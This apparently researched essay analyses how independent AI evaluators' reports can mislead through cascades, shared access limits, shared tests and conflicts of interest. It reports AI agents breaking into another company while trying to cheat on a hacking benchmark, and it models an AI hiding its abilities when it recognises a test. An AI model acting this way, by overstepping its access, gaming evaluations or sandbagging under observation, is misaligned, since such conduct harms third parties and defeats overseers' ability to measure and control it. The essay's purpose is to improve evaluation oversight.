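Five evaluators who can't see each other's judgements all agree only 17% of the time. When all five say yes, the odds that they are right are 69:1, a probability of 98.6%. Five evaluators who report in turn all agree 58% of the time, because the other three follow whenever the first two agree. Five yeses are then no stronger evidence than two, and the probability that they are right is 84%. A regulator who mistakes reports made in turn for independent ones will think the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 70, when it is about 1 in 6.

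Regulators who knew that the evaluators had read each other's verdicts could correct for this by ignoring the last three reports. Most people don't seem to make that correction unprompted. *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (Richardson, Davis and Keil) describes experiments in which participants watched several informants guess which colour of ball was more common in an urn. Each informant had privately drawn one ball. When the informants all agreed, participants trusted them equally whether the informants had announced their guesses in front of each other or in private. When asked directly which kind of agreement was more informative, roughly 35% to 40% of participants defended public agreement, a similar share defended private agreement, and a quarter were indifferent.

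Richardson and colleagues suspect that the urn puzzle gives people little reason to think about copying. They argue that people are more alert to copying when they can see a motive for it, as when a popular team member votes first. A regulator's staff would know which evaluators are most prestigious, so they may do better than the participants did. But they would still need each evaluator to disclose which other conclusions it had seen before reaching its own.

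### Publishing probabilities and evidence

Cascades start because a verdict is too coarse to show what the evaluator found. Suppose the first two of five evaluators find alarming evidence and the other three find reassuring evidence. Together, all the evidence implies a 30% probability that the model has crossed the threshold. The table compares what happens when the evaluators publish verdicts and when they publish probabilities.

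| Evaluator | Own evidence | Its probability, if others publish verdicts | Its verdict | Its probability, if others publish probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alarming | 70% | Yes | 70% |
| 2 | Alarming | 84% | Yes | 84% |
| 3 | Reassuring | 70% | Yes | 70% |
| 4 | Reassuring | 70% | Yes | 50% |
| 5 | Reassuring | 70% | Yes | 30% |

The fourth evaluator cannot tell from the third's yes that the third's tests were reassuring, but it can work this out if the third publishes a probability, because the figure falls from 84% to 70%. By the fifth report, the published probability includes everyone's evidence, so a decision based on it is right 84% of the time, as often as a majority of sealed reports. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly conclude that a cascade never reverses when people see only what others did, but that when they see the information behind those choices, a long enough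 run of contrary evidence changes everyone's behaviour.

This works only if readers know that each figure already includes the earlier ones. A regulator who treated the first evaluator's 70% and the second's 84% as independent findings would multiply their odds (7:3 and 49:9) and get 93%, when the correct answer is the second evaluator's 84%. Evaluators can prevent this mistake by reporting both the likelihood ratio from their own tests and their overall probability after reading everyone else's work. The figures also have to be reasonably precise. If evaluators wrote "likely" for both 84% and 70%, nobody would notice the drop and the cascade would start again.

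Publishing the evidence itself also lets a later evaluator disagree about what it means. An evaluator who had read about the router misconfiguration, for example, could give AISI's results less weight and still learn from them, whereas one who read only that the results "support" a Critical rating would have to accept or reject the whole judgement.

### What people do in experiments

Anderson and Holt tested the theory in the laboratory in 1997. Participants had to guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. Two-thirds of the balls in one urn were of one kind, and two-thirds of those in the other urn were of the other kind. Participants took turns privately drawing a ball and announcing a guess, and each earned money if their guess was right. Two matching guesses are right 80% of the time, and a third person who draws a contrary ball should still make the same guess. A cascade formed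 in most of the rounds where the early guesses made one possible.

Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people in such experiments reason by Bayes' rule. They found little evidence of this, and the rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better. People who give too much weight to their own evidence may do slightly worse themselves, but they leave better information for others. If the second diner in Banerjee's example had followed her own hint to restaurant B, the third would have learned what that hint was and gone to B, and so would everyone after.

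Evaluators who give probabilities are making numerical estimates, which are studied with a different kind of experiment. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times. After each round, the students saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's answers on others, and neither on the rest. They earned money for being close to the truth but not for agreeing.

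When students could see other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the groups did not become significantly more accurate. The researchers also counted the estimates above and below the truth and took the smaller count, which was about one lower in groups that saw other answers. This meant the truth lay further from the middle of their range. Students who saw others' answers nevertheless became more confident than those who answered alone. An outsider would have seen a narrow range of confident answers that was a worse guide to the truth than the groups' wider initial range.

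*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reached a more favourable conclusion. In an online experiment, more than 1,300 people estimated quantities such as the number of calories in a plate of food and could then revise their answers. They were randomly assigned to a decentralised network of 40 people, a centralised network of the same size, or a control condition in which they saw no one else's answers. In the decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of contacts, and the group's average became more accurate. In the centralised networks, one person was connected to everyone else, and according to Penn Engineering these opinion leaders made their groups' estimates worse more often than they improved them.

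Influence helped in the decentralised networks because people who were further from the truth tended to revise their answers more. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards the group's average, the average would have stayed the same. Suppose the true answer is 100, one person guesses 100 and four guess 150, so the average is 140. If the accurate person doesn't move and the other four move halfway to the average, to 145, the new average is 136. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) explains that in a centralised network, the group's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the person in the middle.

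The theoretical paper *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) proves that influence works best when each person's power over the group is exactly proportional to their accuracy. This condition is hard for AI evaluators to meet, because their influence on each other probably depends on budget, fame and access to models, and nobody knows how well these correlate with accuracy.

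Part of the disagreement between the Lorenz and Becker experiments comes from how the first guesses were distributed. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. When the first guesses were spread fairly evenly around their centre, groups with more equal influence made smaller errors. When a few guesses were far too high, groups with less equal influence did better. A few absurd guesses can badly distort a simple average, and a person who happens to be influential is unlikely to have made one of them.

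The Zurich students made many such guesses. The true number of murders was 198, but the average first guess was 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, a kind of average that very large values affect less. It was 174. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so evaluators' judgements probably resemble the case without very large guesses, in which equal influence is preferable. This is an extrapolation, because Almaatouq and colleagues studied only estimates of positive quantities with a known answer.

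The two experiments also measured different things. Becker and colleagues asked whether the average moved closer to the truth, while Lorenz and colleagues also asked how useful the range of answers was to an outsider. Both results could hold for the same group. For example, discussion might move five evaluators' average probability from 60% to 65%, closer to the truth, but shrink their range so much that a regulator no longer sees how uncertain the question is.

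In both experiments, as in Delphi and other procedures with several rounds, every participant gave a private first answer before seeing anyone else's, and the researchers kept those answers. Neither experiment therefore shows that evaluators can safely see each other's judgements from the start.

### Fear of standing alone

This section has so far assumed that everyone wants only to be right. Evaluators also want developers, governments and funders to think well of them, and this can make them copy earlier judgements even when they should have followed their own evidence. Scharfstein and Stein modelled this in 1990 for managers who want to seem able. In Banerjee's summary, some managers have useful information, others have worthless information, and none can tell which kind they have. Herding can then occur with only two people, whereas in Banerjee's own model, where people gain only from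 being right, two people never herd inefficiently.

An evaluator who sees an earlier judgement can have an incentive to copy it. Suppose half of all evaluators are competent and always right, and the other half guess at random. One evaluator has already said yes. If the second agrees, readers who take both reports as honest should raise their estimate that the second is competent from 50% to 60%, because competent evaluators agree with each other more often. If the second disagrees, they should lower it to 33%. Copying therefore doesn't hurt the second evaluator's reputation with readers as long as the truth stays unknown, as it often will for capability thresholds.

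Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the cascade experiment with various payment rules, including one that rewarded people for reports that matched other people's, and observed substantial cascades.

An evaluator may also fear blame from someone with a stake in the answer. *Social Pressure, Transparency, and Voting in Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2019) models a panel of experts who must all approve a project for it to go ahead. Each expert judges a different aspect, much as different AI evaluators specialise in biology, hacking or loss of control. An interested party, such as a job candidate, blames experts who vote no. It can identify them when votes are public, but when votes are secret it learns only the panel's decision, so each expert shares the blame with the others.

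Name-Correa and Yildirim conclude that public voting is better than secret voting when experts have little fear of blame, and worse when they have a lot. For moderate fear, publishing only the number of votes on each side is better than either. Mild fear of blame helps because experts who care only about their own aspect reject too many projects that are good overall, and the fear offsets this. Suppose five experts' scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1. If each expert rejects anything below 0, only 3% of projects pass. The panel would do the most good on average if each approved anything above −2/3, which would let 40% through.

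The argument for public voting does not apply well to dangerous capabilities, because it assumes that a project's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. A model that can take over hardened networks is just as dangerous even if it is useless for making biological weapons. Pressure on evaluators to approve models would therefore lead to more missed dangers without correcting anything. If a developer can punish an unwelcome verdict by giving the evaluator less access next time, there is a good case for hiding who reached which verdict.

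The case for secrecy is weaker when experts are blamed only for votes that turn out to be wrong. Name-Correa and Yildirim also model this kind of blame, and find that experts who face it are less willing to vote against their own evidence when the votes are public. In their model that is a drawback, because they want experts to relax their standards. For AI evaluators it would be an advantage, and a reason to publish names wherever someone will eventually be able to score the judgements.

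### Where sealing helps

If all five evaluators commit before any of them sees another's conclusion, no cascade can start. Sealing doesn't have to cover everyone. Banerjee notes that people who don't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. If the first five of 25 evaluators seal their verdicts, which are then published together, and the other 20 report in turn, the last report is right about 90% of the time, compared with 84% if all 25 report in turn.

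Sealing is less effective against the wish to fit in, because an evaluator can often guess what the others will say. Suppose everyone starts from a 10% probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and one evaluator's tests raise an alarm. That evaluator's probability rises to 21%, but it should still expect a 62% chance that any other evaluator's tests will raise no alarm. Evaluators that cared only about matching each other would therefore all report "no alarm" whatever their tests showed, and their sealed reports would agree perfectly but contain no information about the model.

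A developer's own rating, such as OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6.2 Astra, can also pull evaluators' judgements towards it, even if the evaluators can't see each other's judgements. To prevent this, evaluators would have to commit to their judgements before the developer announced its rating. If that isn't possible, they could at least record whether they knew the rating.

Sealing also doesn't prevent shared errors, such as those caused by a faulty test that all five evaluators use. If the seal ends at publication, it doesn't protect evaluators from blame, because the developer then learns who raised the alarm. To reduce that pressure, someone would have to withhold the evaluators' names or guarantee the evaluators access and funding that the developer can't take away.

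## The case for openness when several parties decide

Sealing protects the evidence in evaluators' reports, but a famous result in economics supports sharing their findings with the people who decide whether to release a model. In *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, Milgrom and Weber (1982) proved that under certain conditions a seller gets a higher average price from an open auction than from sealed bids, and does best by publishing everything they know about the object for sale. The result has little bearing on whether evaluators should read each other's conclusions before reporting their own.

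### Affiliated signals

Milgrom and Weber assume that the bidders' private information is affiliated, so good news for one bidder makes good news for the others more likely. The findings of any two of our five evaluators are affiliated in the same way:

| | Evaluator 2: alarm | Evaluator 2: no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1: alarm | 29% | 21% |
| Evaluator 1: no alarm | 21% | 29% |

The general definition covers any number of people and any scale of findings. For every two possible sets of findings, z and z′, it requires that

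f(z∨z′) × f(z∧z′) ≥ f(z) × f(z′)

Here f gives the probability of a set of findings, z∨z′ takes the higher of the two findings for each person, and z∧z′ takes the lower. If z is "alarm, no alarm" and z′ is "no alarm, alarm", then z∨z′ is two alarms and z∧z′ is no alarms. The inequality therefore compares the product of the table's two 29% cells with the product of its two 21% cells.

Affiliation is a stronger condition than positive correlation. Suppose a developer gives full access to only one of two evaluators, chosen at random. Both get reassuring results on a safe model. On a dangerous model, the evaluator with full access gets an alarming result and the other gets a merely worrying one. The results are positively correlated but not affiliated, because the evaluators never both get alarming results or both get worrying ones.

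De Castro, in *Affiliation, Equilibrium Existence and Revenue Ranking of Auctions*, warns that affiliation is a restrictive condition and that the usual intuition for assuming it may be misleading. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), which explains that year's economics prize for Milgrom and Robert Wilson, cites several tests that support the assumption. Those tests used cost and bid data from auctions, so they provide little evidence about AI evaluators.

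### The winner's curse

Suppose the oil under a tract of seabed is worth $100 million, and five companies estimate its value at $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. The average estimate is right, but if each company bids its own estimate, the most optimistic company wins the tract and loses $20 million. This is the *winner's curse*, and it gets worse with more bidders, because the highest of many estimates tends to be further above the true value. Milgrom and Weber mention petroleum engineers who blamed it for oil companies' low profits on offshore tracts in the 1960s.

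Bidders can protect themselves by bidding less than their estimates. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, inexperienced bidders in laboratory experiments often fail to do this. The Academy also describes studies of real offshore auctions in which companies that owned neighbouring tracts knew more about the oil than their rivals. The rivals broke even on average but lost money on the tracts that the neighbours had not bid for. They should have taken a better-informed company's decision not to bid as a sign that the tract was worth less.

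### Why openness raises the price

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. Each bidder who drops out reveals roughly how low their own estimate was, and the others can adjust theirs. With sealed bids, everyone commits before learning anything about the other estimates. The extra information in an open auction makes the winner's curse less of a threat, so bidders bid more boldly. (With only two bidders this makes no difference, because the auction ends as soon as one drops out.)

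The same reasoning applies to what the seller knows. Suppose a painting is equally likely to be genuine, and worth £100,000, or forged, and worth nothing. Two bidders have each consulted an expert who is right 70% of the time. They submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins but pays the lower bid. Under this rule, each should bid what the painting would be worth if the other's expert agreed with their own, which is about £84,500 after a favourable opinion and £15,500 after an unfavourable one. The winner pays the higher of these amounts only when both opinions are favourable, so the price averages about £35,500.

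Suppose the auction house also has its own expert, who is right 70% of the time too, and publishes that expert's opinion whatever it is. The price then averages £53,200 after a favourable opinion and £20,500 after an unfavourable one. The overall average is £36,800, about £1,300 more than if the house had published nothing.

That gain comes at the bidders' expense. They profit from knowing things their rivals don't, and the published opinion reduces that advantage. The general result, which economists call the *linkage principle*, is that the winner pays more on average when the price depends more closely on affiliated information beyond the winner's own bid.

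The auction house has to commit to publishing before it knows what its expert thinks. Milgrom and Weber compared this policy with publishing only good news, publishing a rough summary, and adding random noise. They proved that no alternative gives a higher average price. If bidders know that a house publishes only favourable opinions, they treat its silence as a bad sign.

### Where the linkage principle fails

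Perry and Reny's *On The Failure of the Linkage Principle in Multi-Unit Auctions* (1997) gives a counterexample to the linkage principle with two units for sale instead of one. Krishna built on it to show that publishing information can also lower the price of a single object when bidders are not alike. Foucault and Lovo's *Linkage principle, Multi-dimensional Signals and Blind Auctions* (2003) identifies a third kind of failure, which occurs when each bidder's information can't be reduced to one number.

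In a simple version of their example, a vase is equally likely to be red or blue. Each of two bidders has a 50% chance of valuing a red vase at £100 and a separate 50% chance of valuing a blue one at £100. Otherwise, the vase is worth nothing to them. Again, the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. If the seller announces the colour, the price is £100 when both bidders like that colour and zero otherwise, so it averages £25. If the seller conceals the colour, each bidder offers the average of their two values, and the price averages £31.25. With five bidders, announcing the colour brings a higher average price, because at least two of them will probably like it. Foucault and Lovo note that portfolio managers sell packages of trades to brokers without revealing their contents.

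Milgrom and Weber discuss some limits. If bidders dislike risk, a little extra information can lower what they are willing to pay. If the seller has set a minimum price, bad news can drive some bidders away unless the seller lowers the minimum to match.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

Evaluators are more like the experts in the painting example than the bidders. A developer deciding whether to release a model is the closest counterpart to a bidder, because it acts on an uncertain estimate and does badly if that estimate is too optimistic. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a company that overpays for an oil tract bears the loss itself, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

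Milgrom and Weber's proof therefore supports giving evaluators' findings to developers. It takes the experts' opinions as given, so it doesn't show how good those opinions would be if the experts had read each other's work before writing. The superiority of open auctions is no reason to ignore the danger of cascades.

Higher revenue also isn't the same as greater accuracy. In the painting example, the published opinion moved about £1,300 from the bidders to the seller and changed nothing else, since the painting is worth the same to whoever wins it. A regulator wants fewer mistaken releases, which the theorem doesn't cover. Sealed bids can convey information very well. Milgrom and Weber note that when many bidders submit sealed bids and the winner pays their own bid, the price can under some conditions come very close to the true value, even if no single bidder could estimate that value accurately.

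The reasoning behind the winner's curse still applies to AI. A developer about to release a model because its tests look reassuring may simply have had the most reassuring results, and other evaluators' findings would help to correct this. The argument against publishing only good news also applies, as long as readers know which tests took place. Otherwise, they can't tell whether an evaluator withheld a bad result or had no result to report.

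The claims that open formats beat sealed ones, and that full disclosure is always best, are only suggestive here because they assume one object, similar bidders and information that fits on a single scale. AI developers differ greatly in size and release many models, and evaluators' findings cover biology, hacking and loss of control. Milgrom and Weber also caution that their analysis is less reasonable for bidders who know each other and compete repeatedly, as AI developers do.

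### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a similar problem, the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises even among people who care only about the common good. If any one of them can take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, the group will take that step too often, because the most optimistic member effectively decides for all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that developers who are trying to act responsibly are still likely to disagree about what is safe.

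Suppose five developers have built similar models, all of them too dangerous to release, and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59%. The chance that at least one releases is therefore 41%. In general, if N developers each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is

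1 − (1 − p)^N

If the developers' errors are identical, perhaps because they all rely on the same flawed test, the chance of at least one wrongful release is only 10%, but when the error occurs, all five release their models. Whether the errors are identical or independent, there is an average of one wrongful release for every two sets of five models. Independent errors are worse if the first release does most of the harm, as it might if a developer published a model for anyone to copy.

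*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, models each person's estimate as the true value of the step plus a random error. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, so the harm is as large as a typical error. One person acting alone would take the step 16% of the time, but at least one of five would take it 58% of the time, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action.

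### Sharing findings between developers

Bostrom and colleagues first consider sharing data and reasoning as a remedy. If our five developers shared their evaluators' findings and all followed the majority, they would release the dangerous models only when at least three of the five had erred. With independent errors, that happens 0.9% of the time instead of 41%. But sharing doesn't oblige anyone to follow the majority. If four developers do and the fifth trusts only its own tests, the chance of a wrongful release rises to about 10%.

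Developers who can't share findings can still allow for the unilateralist's curse by asking how likely their model is to be safe if everyone else with a similar model has decided against release. Suppose five developers have similar models, half of all such models are dangerous, and each developer's tests are right 90% of the time. A developer with reassuring tests would put the chance that its model is safe at 90%. If it then learned that the other four had all found alarming evidence, it should lower that to about 0.1%. Its decision matters most when all the others have decided against release, because otherwise someone else would probably release a similar model anyway.

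Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stricter people should be about acting when they can't communicate. In their example, the true value of the action and people's errors in estimating it vary equally. Someone deciding alone should act whenever their estimate is above zero. If either of two people could act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

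This advice could silence people who are right. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, since most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The only evaluator to find a model dangerous could feel the same pressure to give way. One remedy they propose, "comply in action, defy in thought", avoids this by having people keep their own view and defer to the group only when deciding what to do. Sealed judgements fit well with this remedy, because each evaluator reports what it found and only the decision to release depends on everyone's findings together.

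Publishing findings can itself cause harm. If five evaluators each know how to make a model help with a biological weapon, any one of them could publish the method, and the one most optimistic about the consequences is the most likely to do so. So although the unilateralist's curse is a reason to share findings among the people deciding about release, it is also a reason not to let each evaluator decide alone whether to publish hazardous details.

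### A right of veto

The bias reverses when any member of a group can block a step, as with a treaty that every signatory must ratify. Suppose five judges, who could be developers or evaluators, each have a 10% chance of calling a dangerous model safe and a 10% chance of calling a safe model dangerous. If their errors are independent, the results depend heavily on how many of them must approve a release:

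| Approvals needed | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of holding back a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

When every judge has a veto, the group holds back 41% of safe models, and when any judge can approve a release alone, it releases 41% of dangerous ones, because in both cases one judge's mistake is enough to cause the error.

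The best rule depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one. If half of all models are dangerous, requiring three approvals is best when releasing a dangerous model is less than nine times as bad. Requiring four is best when it is between nine and 729 times as bad, and giving every judge a veto is best only beyond that. Vetoes could therefore make sense for models that might cause a catastrophe, but for lesser harms they hold back too many safe models.

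These figures also hold only if the judges make errors independently. If all five always made the same mistakes, both chances would be 10% however many approvals were needed, and a veto would add no protection.

### The risk of speeding up a race

When developers share evaluation results, they also tell their competitors how capable their models are. AISI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, revealed a good deal about the model's technical skill to OpenAI's rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that when one company announces a breakthrough, others feel pressure to respond with their own releases and often cut planned safety evaluations short.

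*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this worry. Participants chose between safe development and a faster but riskier kind. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each additional round, so nobody knew how long the race would be. The experiment tested whether people responded mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind led them to choose unsafe development. Unlike the players, a company has lawyers, regulators and a reputation to consider, but its managers may well react to a rival's lead in the same way.

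Theoretical models disagree about whether information makes races more dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which firms cut safety to improve their chance of winning and so encourage their competitors to do the same. In that model, the danger is lowest when firms know nobody's capabilities, higher when they know only their own, and highest when they know everyone's. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports a later, more favourable result from Emery-Xu and colleagues, who found that publishing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory.

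The effect of openness therefore depends partly on how close the race is. A developer that learns its nearest rival is a year behind can spend another month on testing and keep its lead. If it learns that the rival is one week behind, it may skip the tests. Withholding this information isn't clearly safer, because a developer that knows nothing about its rivals may assume that they are about to overtake it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing also promotes secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public.

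Developers can also share what they have learned about dangers without sharing everything. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out *more* dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The risks are larger between rival countries. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that cooperation could advance a rival's capabilities or expose secrets. Estimating the danger of AI cyberattacks on a country's infrastructure, for example, may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.

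Evaluators can also limit what competitors learn by sharing results only after a model is on the market. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers whether the British and American institutes should give their pre-release results to similar institutes abroad once the model is out. Sharing them could still damage the institutes' relationship with the developer, though the delay makes that less likely. However, results that arrive after a release can't prevent it, although they may arrive in time for other developers that are about to release something similar.

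A government could avoid some of this delay by acting as a go-between. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, suggests that governments could help competing developers share information and report incidents. Before any developer released its model, a government evaluator with access to everyone's findings could tell each of them only the combined probability that models of this kind are dangerous. Developers would still learn something about their rivals, because dangerous abilities tend to grow with general ability, but they would learn much less than from the scores.

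## Why evaluators make the same mistakes

Evaluators who never see each other's conclusions can still make the same mistake, for example because they used the same faulty answer key or the developer gave them all the same false information. Readers can often spot a shared error like this, but only if the reports contain the right details.

### The same access to the same model

Evaluators who test a model before its release often test the same *checkpoint*, a copy of the model that the developer saved during training. If training then continues, all their results apply to a version that the public never uses. A report should therefore give the checkpoint's name and date, so that readers can compare it with the released model and with the checkpoints in other reports.

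Evaluators also share the limits that the developer sets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They also propose three access levels as a shorthand:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
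|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends questions and reads the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: a limited view inside, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

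The labels don't show how much time the evaluator had, which can matter just as much. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so both would have missed any ability that takes two weeks to draw out. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra for five business days but got four, according to NPR. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

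Charnock and colleagues point out that poor access can also cause false alarms, because evaluators in a hurry can't repeat a surprising test. But poor access, like poor elicitation, mainly undermines reassuring results.

A report can reveal this problem with one line about the evaluator's access, such as "AL1, checkpoint of 3 November, safeguards off, four business days." If two reports contain the same line, the same things were hidden from both evaluators. An evaluator with white-box access but little information should state the two separately, because the access levels are defined as if both increase together.

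In November 2026, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would become embedded assessors with access to the company's internal systems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the company for dictating different terms to each. Different terms do make the four less likely to miss the same things, but they still can if OpenAI withholds something from all of them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

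The four firms are also answering different questions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. So four favourable reports would not be four opinions on whether the same model is safe.

### The same tests and methods

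Good tests take time to build, so evaluators often reuse existing ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) expects automated tests to be among the first that new outside evaluators run, and its guidance focuses on existing tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that benchmark use concentrates on a few well-known datasets.

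Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on ten of them. A model that knows every answer will score 90%. Five evaluators who run the benchmark will all get 90%, and their agreement will look like strong evidence that the model still has gaps. Combining their runs will only make readers more confident in the wrong number. If the questions had leaked into the model's training data, all five would overestimate the model instead.

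To let readers detect this, a report should state each test's version, who wrote the test and whether its questions were public. Private questions are less likely to leak, but they do not solve every problem. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of AI companies, customers and regulators, and found that hiding a benchmark's questions and scoring weights brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. They treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions.

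Elicitation methods spread in the same way. If every evaluator runs a new model inside the same agent software, and the software suits that model badly, they will all underestimate the model. Common reporting standards make reports much easier to compare, but anything a standard's writers overlooked could also be missing from every report that follows it. The same organization may contribute to more than one standard, as METR did with STREAM and AEF-1, according to its *Careers* page.

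A newer common method is to have AI read the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated, spending a total of six days on site. Mother Jones reported that the investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. If evaluators all used the same AI model to read their transcripts, they would all miss whatever it missed. Evaluators should name the model in their report and state how much of its work people checked.

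### The same facts from the developer

Evaluators often depend on the developer to tell them how it trained the model, which safeguards are on, and what its own tests found. If the developer gets one of these wrong, every evaluator starts from the same false premise.

METR and Redwood Research also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, and both worked on devices that OpenAI supplied. They found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI later told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, neither evaluator had verified the fixes. Readers who see both names on the review might think that both organisations had confirmed the fixes, when the only evidence for the fixes is OpenAI's own statement.

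Interviews with staff can expose mistakes in the official account, but only if the evaluator can choose whom to interview. OpenAI decides which employees Apollo Research's embedded team may talk to. Boise State Public Radio reported that if other employees approach the team, it has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that employees are valuable because they tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and request official statements about things they learn informally.

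OpenAI's procedure may still let assessors hear from the people they need. To judge whether it did, readers need to know how many employees the evaluator interviewed and who chose them. The report should also mark each important fact as "we checked this", "the developer told us" or "we could not check". If two reports mark the same fact "the developer told us", readers should treat them as one piece of evidence for it.

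### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to observe them without being detected. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is pretty strong evidence that today's models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

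This source of error is especially troublesome because it can affect evaluators who use different tests and have never met. Suppose that in the five-evaluator case, a model past the threshold has a 10% chance of recognising all five tests and hiding its abilities in each. Otherwise the tests work as before. All five results come back reassuring. The probability of that is

past the threshold: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵ = 10.2%

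short of the threshold: 0.7⁵ = 16.8%

With a prior probability of 50%, the probability that the model is past the threshold is therefore 10.2 ÷ (10.2 + 16.8), or 38%. If models could not recognise tests, it would be 1.4%.

The probability would have been lower, at 27%, after only three reassuring results. These tests often raise false alarms, and a model below the threshold would set off at least one of the five 83% of the time. Five reassuring results therefore begin to suggest that the model has detected what the tests are for and changed its behaviour to pass them. They would be less suspicious if the tests were more accurate.

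Evaluators can report how often the model's written reasoning mentioned a test, and whether its behaviour changed when they made the test more realistic. They can also look at how the model behaves outside tests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, which will examine whether models have tried to subvert the company's intentions during ordinary internal use. Records of ordinary use are less exposed to this error, although a model might also behave well at work because it suspects that someone is watching.

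### The same funders, training and colleagues

People who trained together may worry about the same threats and overlook the same ones, without meaning to mislead anyone. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, looked at the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind AEF-1, and found names that recur across their boards and staff. One METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, had also been a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman argues that many of the members belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its donors give to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

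David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR responded that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

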